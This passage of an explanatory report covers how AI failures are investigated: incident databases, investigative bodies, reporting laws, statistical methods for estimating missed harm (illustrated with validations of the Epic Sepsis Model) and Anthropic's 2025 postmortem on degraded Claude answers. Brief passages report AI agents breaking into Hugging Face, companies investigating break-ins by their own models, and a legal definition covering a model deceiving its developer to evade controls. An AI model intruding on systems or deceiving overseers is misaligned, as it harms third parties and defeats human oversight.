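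NHTSA warns that several companies may report the same crash with different details, which inflates some of its totals. Incidents are harder to count with a chatbot or a diagnostic model. If one fault harms people in fifty hospitals, it could count as one incident or fifty, and Sidhu and colleagues list this question as unsolved. A reviewer can put off the decision by keeping one record for each person harmed and noting which records seem to share a fault.

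Grading each case as confirmed, probable or possible lets the reviewer check later whether a finding holds among the confirmed cases alone. The reviewer then searches for unreported cases, especially in places that have sent no complaints. A clinic may have no complaints because nothing went wrong there, or because its patients didn't know whom to tell.

### What outsiders can infer from public databases

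Reviewers without access to the company often start from press reports. The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository accept submissions from the public, and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor gathers cases from news media. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) proposed an early method for inferring likely technical causes from such material.

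An annotator begins with the system's goal, which is nearly always clear from the reports. The annotator then uses earlier incidents involving systems with the same goal to infer what technology the system probably used, and those that share both the goal and the technology to infer what probably went wrong. Expert knowledge fills gaps at both steps. The annotator marks each label "known" or "potential", depending on how certain it is, and links it to the passage that supports it.

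One of their examples is a 2017 case in which Facebook's translation software turned a Palestinian man's "good morning" into "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. A newspaper reader can easily tell that the software was meant to translate, but would find it much harder to establish whether thin training data or some other fault caused the error.

Pittaras and McGregor tried the method on 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time. Slightly more than half of the labels were only "potential", and the average incident received 3.8 technical causes, so the result is a list of possible causes. The method also uses earlier labels as evidence for later ones, so a wrong guess can spread. Nobody can check the labels without the companies' records.

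A reviewer can still use these databases to check whether a similar system has failed in a similar way before, and whether its maker had public warning. They cannot provide a failure rate, because they do not count the occasions when a system worked. A rise in entries may mean more failures or more journalists looking for them, and failures that nobody noticed will not appear.

### Who investigates

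#### An independent board

Under its "party system", the NTSB invites manufacturers' technical staff to help with investigations, which gives it access to knowledge it could not maintain in-house for every product. Federal law bars the use of the board's accident reports in lawsuits for damages, although litigants can use its investigators' factual reports. Engineers therefore have somewhat less reason to guard what they say.

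Independence lets the board criticise everyone involved. In the Ford investigation, it faulted both the company's design and the "insufficient federal oversight" of partial automation, a criticism that a regulator would find hard to make of itself. The board could also check Ford's explanations. Ford suggested that a sudden loss of power might have stopped one module from recording the San Antonio crash, but police footage showed the car's hazard lights flashing afterwards.

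One objection is that the party system lets the manufacturer take part in the investigation but excludes lawyers for the injured. The board is also slow and selective. Its report on the Ford crashes came out two years after they happened, and it could never examine thousands of crashes in such depth. It also can only recommend changes, not require them. After a mid-air collision near Washington killed 67 people in 2025, the board made 33 recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration. Shepardson (2026) reports in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’* that the board rejected 11 of the responses. For example, the aviation agency had not agreed to require a warning system that the board's chair said could have alerted the airline pilot 59 seconds before impact. That case did not involve AI, but a board for AI with the same powers would also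 be unable to require changes.

#### A regulator

NHTSA can order every manufacturer to hand over data, as it did with the Standing General Order, and it can force a recall. It can also compare companies. But a regulator mainly looks for a defect or a broken rule, so it may miss a confusing display that breaks no rule. Companies have reason to answer its questions through lawyers, and the regulator's own omissions may have contributed to the harm.

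Some public bodies that examine AI cannot compel developers to cooperate. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports that a British parliamentary committee has complained that developers deal with the AI Security Institute only voluntarily. The committee wants a single statutory body that can impose sanctions.

#### A health safety body

England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body examines risks to patients without assigning blame. It can demand documents and enter premises, and the law restricts disclosure of what staff tell it. This protection should make it easier for a nurse to admit that she, or everyone on the ward, ignored a warning. But injured patients and their families may reasonably resent the secrecy. The body also cannot compel a hospital to adopt its recommendations. A government-commissioned review in 2025 proposed moving its work into the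 Care Quality Commission, the regulator that inspects hospitals, which might make staff speak less freely.

#### The company itself

A company investigating its own failure can begin at once, before logs expire, and nobody else knows the system as well. Many failures are also too small for any public body to take up. But the company has a stake in the answer, as AECL did when it assured hospitals that its machine could not overdose a patient. SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* reports the same criticism of AI companies that investigate break-ins by their own models. A silent failure adds another difficulty, because the people reviewing the monitoring may be the ones who chose its indicators.

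Even a company that wants to be candid takes a legal risk by reporting a failure. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that a good report states what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it, all of which a plaintiff or prosecutor could use. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* proposes trying out legal protection for early, frank reports, along with independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents. Turri suggests an anonymous channel for engineers to report failures.

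### Duties to report an AI incident

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act sets deadlines for providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, credit and medicine. According to Sidhu and colleagues, a provider has 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death, and 15 days to report other serious incidents. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until those dates, Article 73 will probably produce few reports. Article 55 already places a separate reporting duty on developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

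California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose systems, to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), and uses California's definition.

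Of these laws, only the EU's covers much slow, diffuse harm. It counts harm that a system causes indirectly, as well as breaches of the law protecting fundamental rights, so a European version of the cost-predicting program might qualify. The provider would still have to find out about the bias first. California's definition requires death, bodily injury or a catastrophic risk that materialises. The one exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. None of the three laws covers any other kind of near miss. When OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026, California officials said that the incident did not meet the threshold, according to GovAI.

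A reporting deadline that starts at discovery does little to prevent late discovery. Hoefer describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay, most of which came before Anthropic detected the tip.

US federal rules for AI incidents in general remain mostly voluntary. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the federal agencies for technical standards (NIST), national security (NSA) and cybersecurity (CISA), asks developers to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly, but it covers only highly capable agents, mainly during training and evaluation. The agencies also want reports of near misses. In October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force went further and said that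 developers must disclose incidents immediately, then assigned an official to design the process. A bill in Congress would set a legal deadline of seven days after discovery for reports to the Commerce Department, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*.

### Proposals for an AI investigation board

By the start of December 2026 the United States had no equivalent of the NTSB for AI, but members of Congress had proposed several bodies. Senator Edward Markey's bill, introduced in September, comes closest. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*, the bill would create an independent five-member board that could subpoena evidence, would have to publish its findings and would have an anonymised system for reporting near misses.

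On 18 November Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would place a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside the cybersecurity agency CISA. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* notes that the board could not enforce rules or assign liability. An earlier bill, published by the Office of Senator Warner (2026), would set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board within NIST, the standards agency.

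House members have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. It plans to use its members' contacts in industry and government to assess the causes of AI incidents, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That may help Congress respond quickly, but it falls well short of an investigation by trained staff with a right to see the logs.

Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors may have to reintroduce it. The Markey and Luttrell–Torres boards would also focus on major cybersecurity incidents. A hospital model that misses sick patients for years involves no intrusion, so it might never come before either board.

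## Measuring the harm without the dashboard

Confirmed complaints show that people are being harmed, but not how many, since when, or how many would have been harmed anyway. The dashboard is little help here, because its failure is part of what the reviewer has to explain. The reviewer therefore needs records that the system neither produces nor filters.

### Where independent records come from

In a hospital, such records include laboratory results, treatment orders and doctors' notes. On the road, they include footage from other people's cameras, such as those on the Texas school buses that Waymo's taxis passed. Death and cancer registries also cover people who had already left the place where the harm began. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports deaths among patients with sepsis, a life-threatening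 reaction to infection, at four American health systems. In 755 of the hospital visits with sepsis, the patient died in hospital, but in 906 the patient died within 30 days. Counting only deaths in hospital would have missed at least 151 of those 906, or one in six.

Complaints can reveal harms that no database has a field for, but the people who complain are rarely typical of those affected. Reviewers can correct for this by drawing a random sample from everything the system handled, including the cases it passed. An expert then judges each case without seeing the system's output.

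### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

*External validation* means testing a model on people whose data was not used to develop it, preferably with testers who have no stake in the result. A well-documented example is the Epic Sepsis Model, released in 2018 by Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software to more than half of American hospitals. The model gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold chosen by the hospital. Epic had developed and validated the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

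In June 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and other University of Michigan researchers published what they described as the first independent validation of the Epic Sepsis Model. They reviewed the records of every adult admitted to the university's hospitals between 6 December 2018 and 20 October 2019. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) gives the totals as 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospitalisations.

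The researchers used a definition of sepsis close to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) instead of relying on Epic's labels, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. They also excluded the model's scores for patients it flagged only after a clinician had intervened, since such alerts come too late to be warnings. By their definition, sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations, or 7%.

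The model's AUC, the measure of how well it ranks patients by risk, was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* gives the results at the hospital's own alert threshold, which was within Epic's recommended range. The model alerted staff to 18% of all hospitalised patients, but it caught only 33% of those with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Those percentages imply roughly these counts:

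| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 840 | 6,080 |
| No alert | 1,710 | 29,820 |

A dashboard that tracks what happens after each alert covers only the top row. It would show staff that most alerts are false, which they probably know already, but it would not show them the 1,710 missed cases.

A hospital without a research team could still have estimated that number. If reviewers had read 200 randomly chosen records from the hospitalisations without an alert, they could have expected to find about 11 cases of sepsis, give or take 3. Scaling up to all 31,500 such hospitalisations gives about 1,700 missed cases, give or take 500. Even this rough estimate would have been enough to show that the model was missing more cases than it caught.

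### Why Epic's figures were higher

Epic had counted patients as having sepsis if their hospital billed for it, and hospitals differ in how they bill. It had also set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Singh objected that clinicians miss sepsis, so a model trained on these labels learns to predict which cases they will recognise and when. He disagreed with Epic about what to count, but did not accuse it of an error in its analysis.

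The original model also used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and ordered them could raise the patient's score. The model would then appear to have found what the doctor already suspected. Later research supports this explanation. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance when researchers used only data from before patients with sepsis had received tests or treatment.

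Epic replied that hospitals need to tune the model before they use it. It said the Michigan threshold would suit a rapid-response team that wants to flag as many possible cases as it can, while a higher one would suit attending physicians and nurses. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alerts but more missed cases. The choice of threshold also cannot explain the low AUC, which takes every possible threshold into account.

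Epic also argued that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. The researchers had written that the model identified "only 7% of patients with sepsis who were missed by a clinician". Both sides were probably describing the same patients, because 183 is 7% of 2,552, the total number of sepsis cases. If so, the 7% is not a share of the cases clinicians missed, and the model identified a somewhat larger share of those than the quotation suggests.

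In 2022 Epic released a second version, with a different type of model that hospitals can train on their own patients' data. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires signs of organ dysfunction around the time of a suspected infection. Epic had begun work on the new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study came out, so the study can't have been the original reason for the change. In August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

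### What later evaluations found

At two emergency departments in Houston, alerts from the first version of the Epic sepsis model often came too late. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, examined 145,885 visits there. Over the whole hospital stay, the model alerted staff in 2,253 of 5,433 sepsis cases, but half of those alerts came after the sepsis had begun, so at most about one case in five had an advance warning.

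The second version is clearly better. Wong, Currey and colleagues ran both versions on the same 227,091 patient visits. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across health systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. False alerts remained common. When the threshold at each site was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

Those figures leave out some patients. The new model is unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded anyone who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. At Michigan, this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. If those cases count as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there rather than 60%. Counting them that way may be harsh, since an early warning could hardly have helped patients who met the criteria so soon after arriving. But a reviewer who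 wants to know how many people the system failed to protect should at least report the excluded cases.

The alerts can also affect the records that reviewers use to check them. Under Sepsis-3, a patient has a suspected infection if staff order a culture and give antibiotics. An alert may prompt staff to do both, which makes the alert look correct. The count also misses patients whose sepsis nobody recognises or treats. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that the rate of recorded sepsis did not change significantly after the new version arrived, which offers some reassurance.

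A hospital can avoid the problem by storing the model's scores without showing them to anyone. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) used this method for 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, and compared the same scores with three definitions of sepsis.

| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUC |
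|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The number of cases varies by a factor of 2.5 for the same patients, so a reviewer needs to choose the definition before seeing the results and also report the results under the alternatives. Under Sepsis-3, the AUC also fell to 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues used only scores from before the first order for lactic acid, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis. Part of the new version's accuracy may therefore still come from doctors' suspicions, though Wong, Currey and colleagues found a much smaller drop in a similar test.

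Dutta and colleagues checked their database queries and definitions against 35 randomly chosen patient records. The check was sensible, but the sample was small. If 8% of the labels were wrong, a sample of 35 would have about a one in twenty chance of containing no errors.

Results also depend on whether reviewers count patients or predictions. The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version silently on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area. The usual method takes one score per hospitalisation. For patients who developed sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours beforehand, and for everyone else, the highest of the whole stay. This method gave an AUC of 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. When the researchers tested, hour by hour, whether a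 patient's recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The hourly figures are closer to what a nurse experiences, although they depend on the choice of eight hours. The researchers used Epic's general version without training it on local patients, which may have lowered both results.

None of these studies measured whether the model changed the number of deaths. A missed alert does no harm if a doctor spots the sepsis anyway, but it may do a lot of harm if the staff have come to rely on the alerts.

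### Estimating the cases nobody recorded

The Michigan researchers could search every patient's record, but many reviewers have only incomplete lists, such as an internal log and a file of complaints. These reviewers can use *capture-recapture* to estimate how many events are missing from both. Biologists count fish the same way. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and later check what share of a new catch is marked.

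Suppose that the log contains 40 harmful events and the complaints contain 30, with 6 events in both. The log therefore includes 6 of the 30 events that people complained about, or 20%. If it is equally likely to include any other event, it holds 20% of all events, so the total is 40 / 0.20 = 200. In general,

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 40 × 30 / 6 = 200,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the two lists and *m* is the number of events on both. The log saw one event in five. The two lists together name 64 different events, which leaves about 136 that nobody recorded.

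An estimate that depends on six events is imprecise. The overlap could easily have been four or eight by chance, which would have made the total 300 or 150. Matching errors matter as much. If complaints leave out names and dates, the reviewer may not recognise that two entries describe the same event, which makes the overlap too small and the estimate too high.

The formula also assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an event on one is no more or less likely to be on the other. Serious events often break this assumption, because they are more likely both to enter the log and to provoke a complaint. In this example there really are 200 events, and the lists are the same size as before:

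| | Real events | In the log | In complaints | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 50 | 25 | 20 | 10 |
| Mild | 150 | 15 | 10 | 1 |
| All | 200 | 40 | 30 | 11 |

The formula now gives 40 × 30 / 11, or about 109, little more than half the true number. The reviewer can fix this by estimating each group separately and adding the results, 25 × 20 / 10 = 50 and 15 × 10 / 1 = 150, to get 200. In practice an overlap of one event is far too small to trust, but a large gap between the combined and separate estimates is a warning that the lists are not independent.

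Dependence can also push the estimate up. If the log mostly covers large hospitals and the complaints come mostly from small clinics, few events will appear on both lists, and the formula will overestimate the total. The same happens if customer service staff close a complaint without logging it. The estimate leaves out events that have no chance of reaching either list, such as injuries that the patient never learns about. Before using the formula, a reviewer should find out how an event gets onto each list and whether one list feeds the other.

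### Finding when the harm began

A total does not show when a system began to fail. Monthly harm rates may, but a gradual rise is hard to tell from chance, and a change in the middle of a month gets diluted. The *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, instead adds up evidence case by case. Reviewers put the cases in order of when the system handled them, with each outcome taken from independent records, and calculate

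*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t* − 1) + *w*).

*S* starts at zero. The weight *w* is the natural logarithm of an outcome's probability at the higher harm rate divided by its probability at the normal rate. To detect a rise from 5% to 10%, a harmful outcome gets ln(0.10 / 0.05) = +0.693, and a harmless one gets ln(0.90 / 0.95) = −0.054. It takes about 13 harmless outcomes to offset one harmful one. *S* never goes below zero, so a long good period can't hide a later problem.

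Suppose that patients 3, 8, 11 and 13 come to harm and the reviewer has set the alarm at 2:

| Patients | Outcome | *S* after the last of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | No harm | 0 |
| 3 | Harm | 0.693 |
| 4–7 | No harm | 0.477 |
| 8 | Harm | 1.170 |
| 9–10 | No harm | 1.062 |
| 11 | Harm | 1.755 |
| 12 | No harm | 1.701 |
| 13 | Harm | 2.394 |

The sum passes 2 at patient 13. To estimate when the harm began, the reviewer finds the last time *S* was zero, which was after patient 2. The best estimate is therefore that the rate rose at about patient 3. The reviewer can then compare that patient's date with the dates of software updates and staffing changes.

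A higher alarm level produces fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real rise. For these weights, the approximate averages are:

| Alarm level | Patients between false alarms, at a 5% rate | Patients until detection, at a 10% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 380 | 65 |
| 3 | 1,300 | 110 |
| 4 | 3,900 | 160 |

Each step up makes false alarms about three times rarer, and at a 10% harm rate the extra 45 to 50 patients include about five who come to harm. A hospital that handles 1,000 such cases a month would get two or three false alarms a month at level 2, which may be acceptable for live monitoring of a serious harm. A reviewer looking back over several years of data should expect some alarms by chance at any of these levels, and needs to set the level beforehand. Otherwise the reviewer can too easily choose a level that supports a date already under suspicion.

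The method also assumes that the normal rate would have stayed at 5%. If a hospital starts to admit sicker patients, the sum will climb even if the system works as well as before. Reviewers can allow for this by calculating each patient's weights from that patient's own expected risk, provided that estimate does not come from the system under review.

### How much harm would have happened anyway

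Some patients with sepsis die even with prompt treatment, so reviewers estimate the *excess harm*, which is the harm that occurred minus the harm that would have occurred without the system. Nobody can observe the second amount, so reviewers estimate it from places or periods that didn't have the system. They still have to trace the excess harm to a cause.

#### Comparison sites

Suppose a hospital introduces a system and deaths among its sepsis patients rise from 100 to 130 per 1,000. At a similar hospital without the system, they rise from 90 to 105 over the same period. The estimated excess is (130 − 100) − (105 − 90) = 15 deaths per 1,000 patients. Subtracting each hospital's earlier rate removes any lasting difference between them, such as one having older patients.

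The result holds only if deaths at both hospitals would have risen by the same amount without the system. If the first hospital began accepting difficult cases from nearby clinics in the same year, reviewers would wrongly blame the system for those patients' deaths. Reviewers can check whether the two death rates moved together over several earlier years, but this can't rule out a change that coincided with the system's arrival.

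The system may also perform differently at different sites. The original Epic model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. An estimate of excess harm from a community hospital may therefore be too low for a cancer centre.

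#### Staggered rollout

Large organisations often introduce a system at one site after another, so the sites that don't have it yet can serve as a comparison. The four health systems that Wong, Currey and colleagues studied began using the second version of Epic's model in August 2023, October 2023, August 2024 and November 2024. A reviewer could compare changes in deaths at the early sites with changes at the sites still waiting. But all four had used the first version before, so the comparison would measure the effect of replacing one model with another, not the effect of having a model at all.

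Managers usually don't choose the order of the rollout at random. If they start with the hospital that has just had its worst year, its death rate will probably fall the next year anyway, and a harmful system can look harmless. Drawing the order by lot prevents this, but it has to be done before the rollout starts. Staff who work at several sites can also carry new habits to hospitals still waiting for the system. Effects may change over time, for instance as nurses learn to ignore false alerts, so a site that has had the system for a year is a poor comparison for one that has just received it.

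#### Interrupted time series

When every site gets the system on the same day, reviewers can only compare each site with its own past. They fit a trend to the months before the change, extend it forward, and treat the gap between this projection and what happened as the system's effect. Using a trend instead of a single "before" figure keeps them from blaming the system for a death rate that was already rising. But they can't separate the system's effect from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time.

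The COVID-19 pandemic was an extreme case. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from the original Epic model. For eight weeks before the first COVID-19 patient arrived, the model flagged a steady 9% or 10% of patients a day. Three weeks after that arrival, it flagged 21%. Total alerts were 43% higher than three weeks before the arrival, though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which left them with sicker patients on average, and the researchers considered that enough to explain the higher percentage, even though the rise looks like a software fault on a chart. They did not measure whether the alerts were accurate, so the model may have got worse as well.

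In April 2020 the University of Michigan paused the alerts because nurses said there were too many. Anyone who compared deaths there before and after the pause might blame the pause for deaths from COVID-19. Hospitals that kept their alerts on would make a better comparison, but only if the pandemic reached them at about the same time and was similarly severe there.

Reviewers can also check an outcome that the system could not have affected. If a sepsis model caused a rise in deaths, deaths should not have risen as much among patients it never scored. If they rose equally in both groups, the cause is more likely something that affected the whole hospital, such as a shortage of nurses.

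## Tracing a decline to a change in the model or its servers

Once reviewers know roughly when the harm began, they can look for what changed around then. In an AI service, that could be the model, the *system prompt* (standing instructions the provider places before every conversation), the software that passes requests to the model, or the servers that run it. Engineers can change any of these without changing the model name users see.

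The most detailed public accounts of such a search come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Both sell consumer services, and both were reviewing themselves. Their two main reviews report no injuries, but are useful here because their methods are unusually well documented.

### Freezing, replaying and halving

Engineers start by saving everything that could affect an answer, including the exact versions of the model, system prompt, software and settings, and any documents or stored memories the system consulted. They also note which type of chip handled the request. Without these records, a routine update during the review can make the fault disappear before anyone has explained it.

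Next they *replay* recorded inputs, which means running them again through the frozen system and through a version from before the decline. If only the frozen system gives bad answers, the cause lies in the differences between the two. Engineers then change one element at a time to see which change stops the bad answers. They might pair the new model with the old prompt, or run the same model on another type of chip.

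That becomes slow when there are many differences, so engineers search by halves, which programmers call *bisection*. Suppose a company made 100 changes between the last good version and the first bad one. Engineers rebuild the system as it stood after the 50th change. If that version is faulty, the cause is among the first 50 changes; otherwise, it is among the last 50. They keep halving the remaining group and reach a single change in at most seven tests.

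All of this works well for a fault that appears every time. AI services cause trouble at each step:

- Because many models choose their words partly at random, one run per version is not a test.
- Logs may omit something that mattered, such as an earlier part of the conversation or the server that answered. The replay then recreates a different situation. (Records of AI agents, which act on outside websites and files, are harder still to replay.)
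- Privacy rules may stop engineers from reading the conversations that went wrong.
- There may be several faults. If engineers undo one of them and the bad answers continue, they may wrongly clear it.

Two changes can also be harmful only in combination. An engineer who adds each one alone to the old version will find nothing wrong, but removing either one from the new version would fix the problem, so it is worth testing in both directions.

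### The arithmetic of rare faults

If a fault affects a share *p* of requests, the chance that *n* independent trials all miss it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, that has to fall to 0.05, which gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

For a fault in 0.8% of requests, *n* is 373. The table applies the formula to the shares that Anthropic reported for one fault at different times and on different platforms.

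| Share of requests affected | Trials needed for a 95% chance of seeing the fault | Chance that 20 trials all miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 18 | 3% |
| 0.8% | 373 | 85% |
| 0.18% | 1,663 | 96% |
| 0.0004% | about 749,000 | over 99.9% |

An engineer who tries a user's request 20 times and gets 20 good answers has learned very little about a fault that affects 0.8% of requests.

The problem gets worse in a binary search. With 373 trials per test, each faulty version has a 5% chance of passing, and one such mistake sends the search into the wrong half. If all seven versions tested are faulty, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95^7, or 30%. Reducing that to 5% takes about 616 trials per test, or about 4,300 in all.

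Even these numbers hold only if engineers can recognise the fault when they see it. If 5% of answers are bad anyway and the fault raises the figure to 5.8%, a single bad answer can't show that the fault is present, so engineers have to compare rates. They would need about 12,500 runs on each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard.

The trials must also be independent. If a service keeps sending a conversation to the same server, 373 messages in that conversation test only one server and count as little more than a single trial.

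### Anthropic's three faults of August 2025

In early August 2025, some users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. At first Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only late in the month, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces them to three faults in the company's infrastructure.

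The first bug was a routing error. Some requests to Sonnet 4, one of the Claude models, went to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version that could read much longer texts. The second was a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's chips for AI. It occasionally made the model give a high probability to words or characters that made no sense in context, so an answer in English might contain a Thai greeting, or a piece of code an obvious syntax error. The third was in the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for those chips, and it could exclude the most likely next word from the model's options.

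| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 August | The routing error begins, affecting 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests |
| 25 August | The wrong setting begins to corrupt answers from Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 |
| 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both) | New code for choosing words exposes the compiler fault |
| 29 August | A routine change in how Anthropic spreads traffic sends more requests to the wrong servers, and complaints jump |
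| 31 August | In the worst hour, the routing error affects 16% of Sonnet 4 requests |
| 2 September | Engineers undo the wrong setting |
| 4 September | They begin to roll out a routing fix and undo the new word-choosing code for Haiku 3.5 |
| 12 September | They undo that code for Opus 3 as well |

#### Why the evaluations missed it

Anthropic relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. According to the postmortem, the evaluations did not capture the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. Anthropic admitted it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

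A benchmark could have picked up little of the routing error's effect. If engineers had sent a 500-question test through the live service in mid-August, about four questions would have reached the wrong servers. Even if Claude had failed all four as a result, the score would have dropped by only 0.8 percentage points, while chance alone typically moves a score of 80% on such a test by about 1.8 points. A test on separate servers would have missed the error altogether.

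#### Why the complaints seemed to contradict one another

The faults had different symptoms and affected different models and platforms at different rates. The routing error peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service but stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, so a developer who used Claude through Google could truthfully report that nothing was wrong.

Routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to a wrong server, the follow-up messages were likely to go there too. Some users therefore got a long run of worse answers while others got none. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to a wrong server. The share of requests misrouted was much smaller, but each person sends many requests. Even if only 0.8% of requests were misrouted, each independently of the others, someone who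 sent 45 would have had a 30% chance of at least one going to a wrong server.

The timing also misled people. Complaints jumped on 29 August, when a traffic change exposed more requests to an error that had begun 24 days earlier. Anthropic did not immediately connect the complaints to the change. If engineers had done so and only reversed the change, the error would still have affected the original 0.8% of requests.

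#### How engineers isolated each fault

Foreign characters in an English answer are easy to recognise, and engineers reversed the faulty setting that caused them eight days after it went live. The routing error, which only lowered the quality of answers, lasted 30 days before engineers began to deploy a fix. The postmortem does not explain how they found the routing error, but Anthropic credits users' specific examples with helping to isolate the faults. Those examples mattered more than they might have elsewhere, because internal privacy controls limit engineers' access to conversations, particularly ones that users have not submitted as feedback.

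The compiler fault was the hardest to trace. To choose each word, Claude's software computes a probability for every candidate, discards the unlikely ones and picks at random from the rest. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most likely candidate sometimes disappeared when they set the randomness to zero, and they added a workaround. By August 2025, they believed the underlying cause was that some steps handled the probabilities at 16-bit precision and others at 32-bit, so different steps could rank different candidates first. They corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround.

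But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault. A shortcut for finding the most likely candidates sometimes returned completely wrong results, though only for certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together. Whether the shortcut failed also depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

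Engineers eventually wrote a short program that reproduced the error without the rest of Claude. When they varied one element, the hardware, and ran the program on ordinary processors, it gave correct results, which located the fault in the combination of compiler and chip. A search by halves would have ended at the August rewrite, where the symptom first appeared. Undoing the rewrite restored good answers, but the defective shortcut was older than the rewrite.

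The compiler fault definitely affected Haiku 3.5. Engineers never reproduced it on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the code there as a precaution. That was sensible for users, but it left open whether the fault had affected Sonnet 4. The other two faults affected that model in the same weeks, so an end to complaints could not show whether the compiler fault had contributed.

Anthropic then replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation, which was slightly less efficient, and added a test for unexpected characters. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones. It promised to run quality checks continuously on the live service and build tools for investigating users' reports while protecting their privacy.

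### A second round in spring 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (23 April 2026) again attributed a decline to three separate changes, and again the company's evaluations had not at first reproduced what users described. This time the servers were working properly. All three changes were in Claude Code and related products, which add software and instructions around the model.

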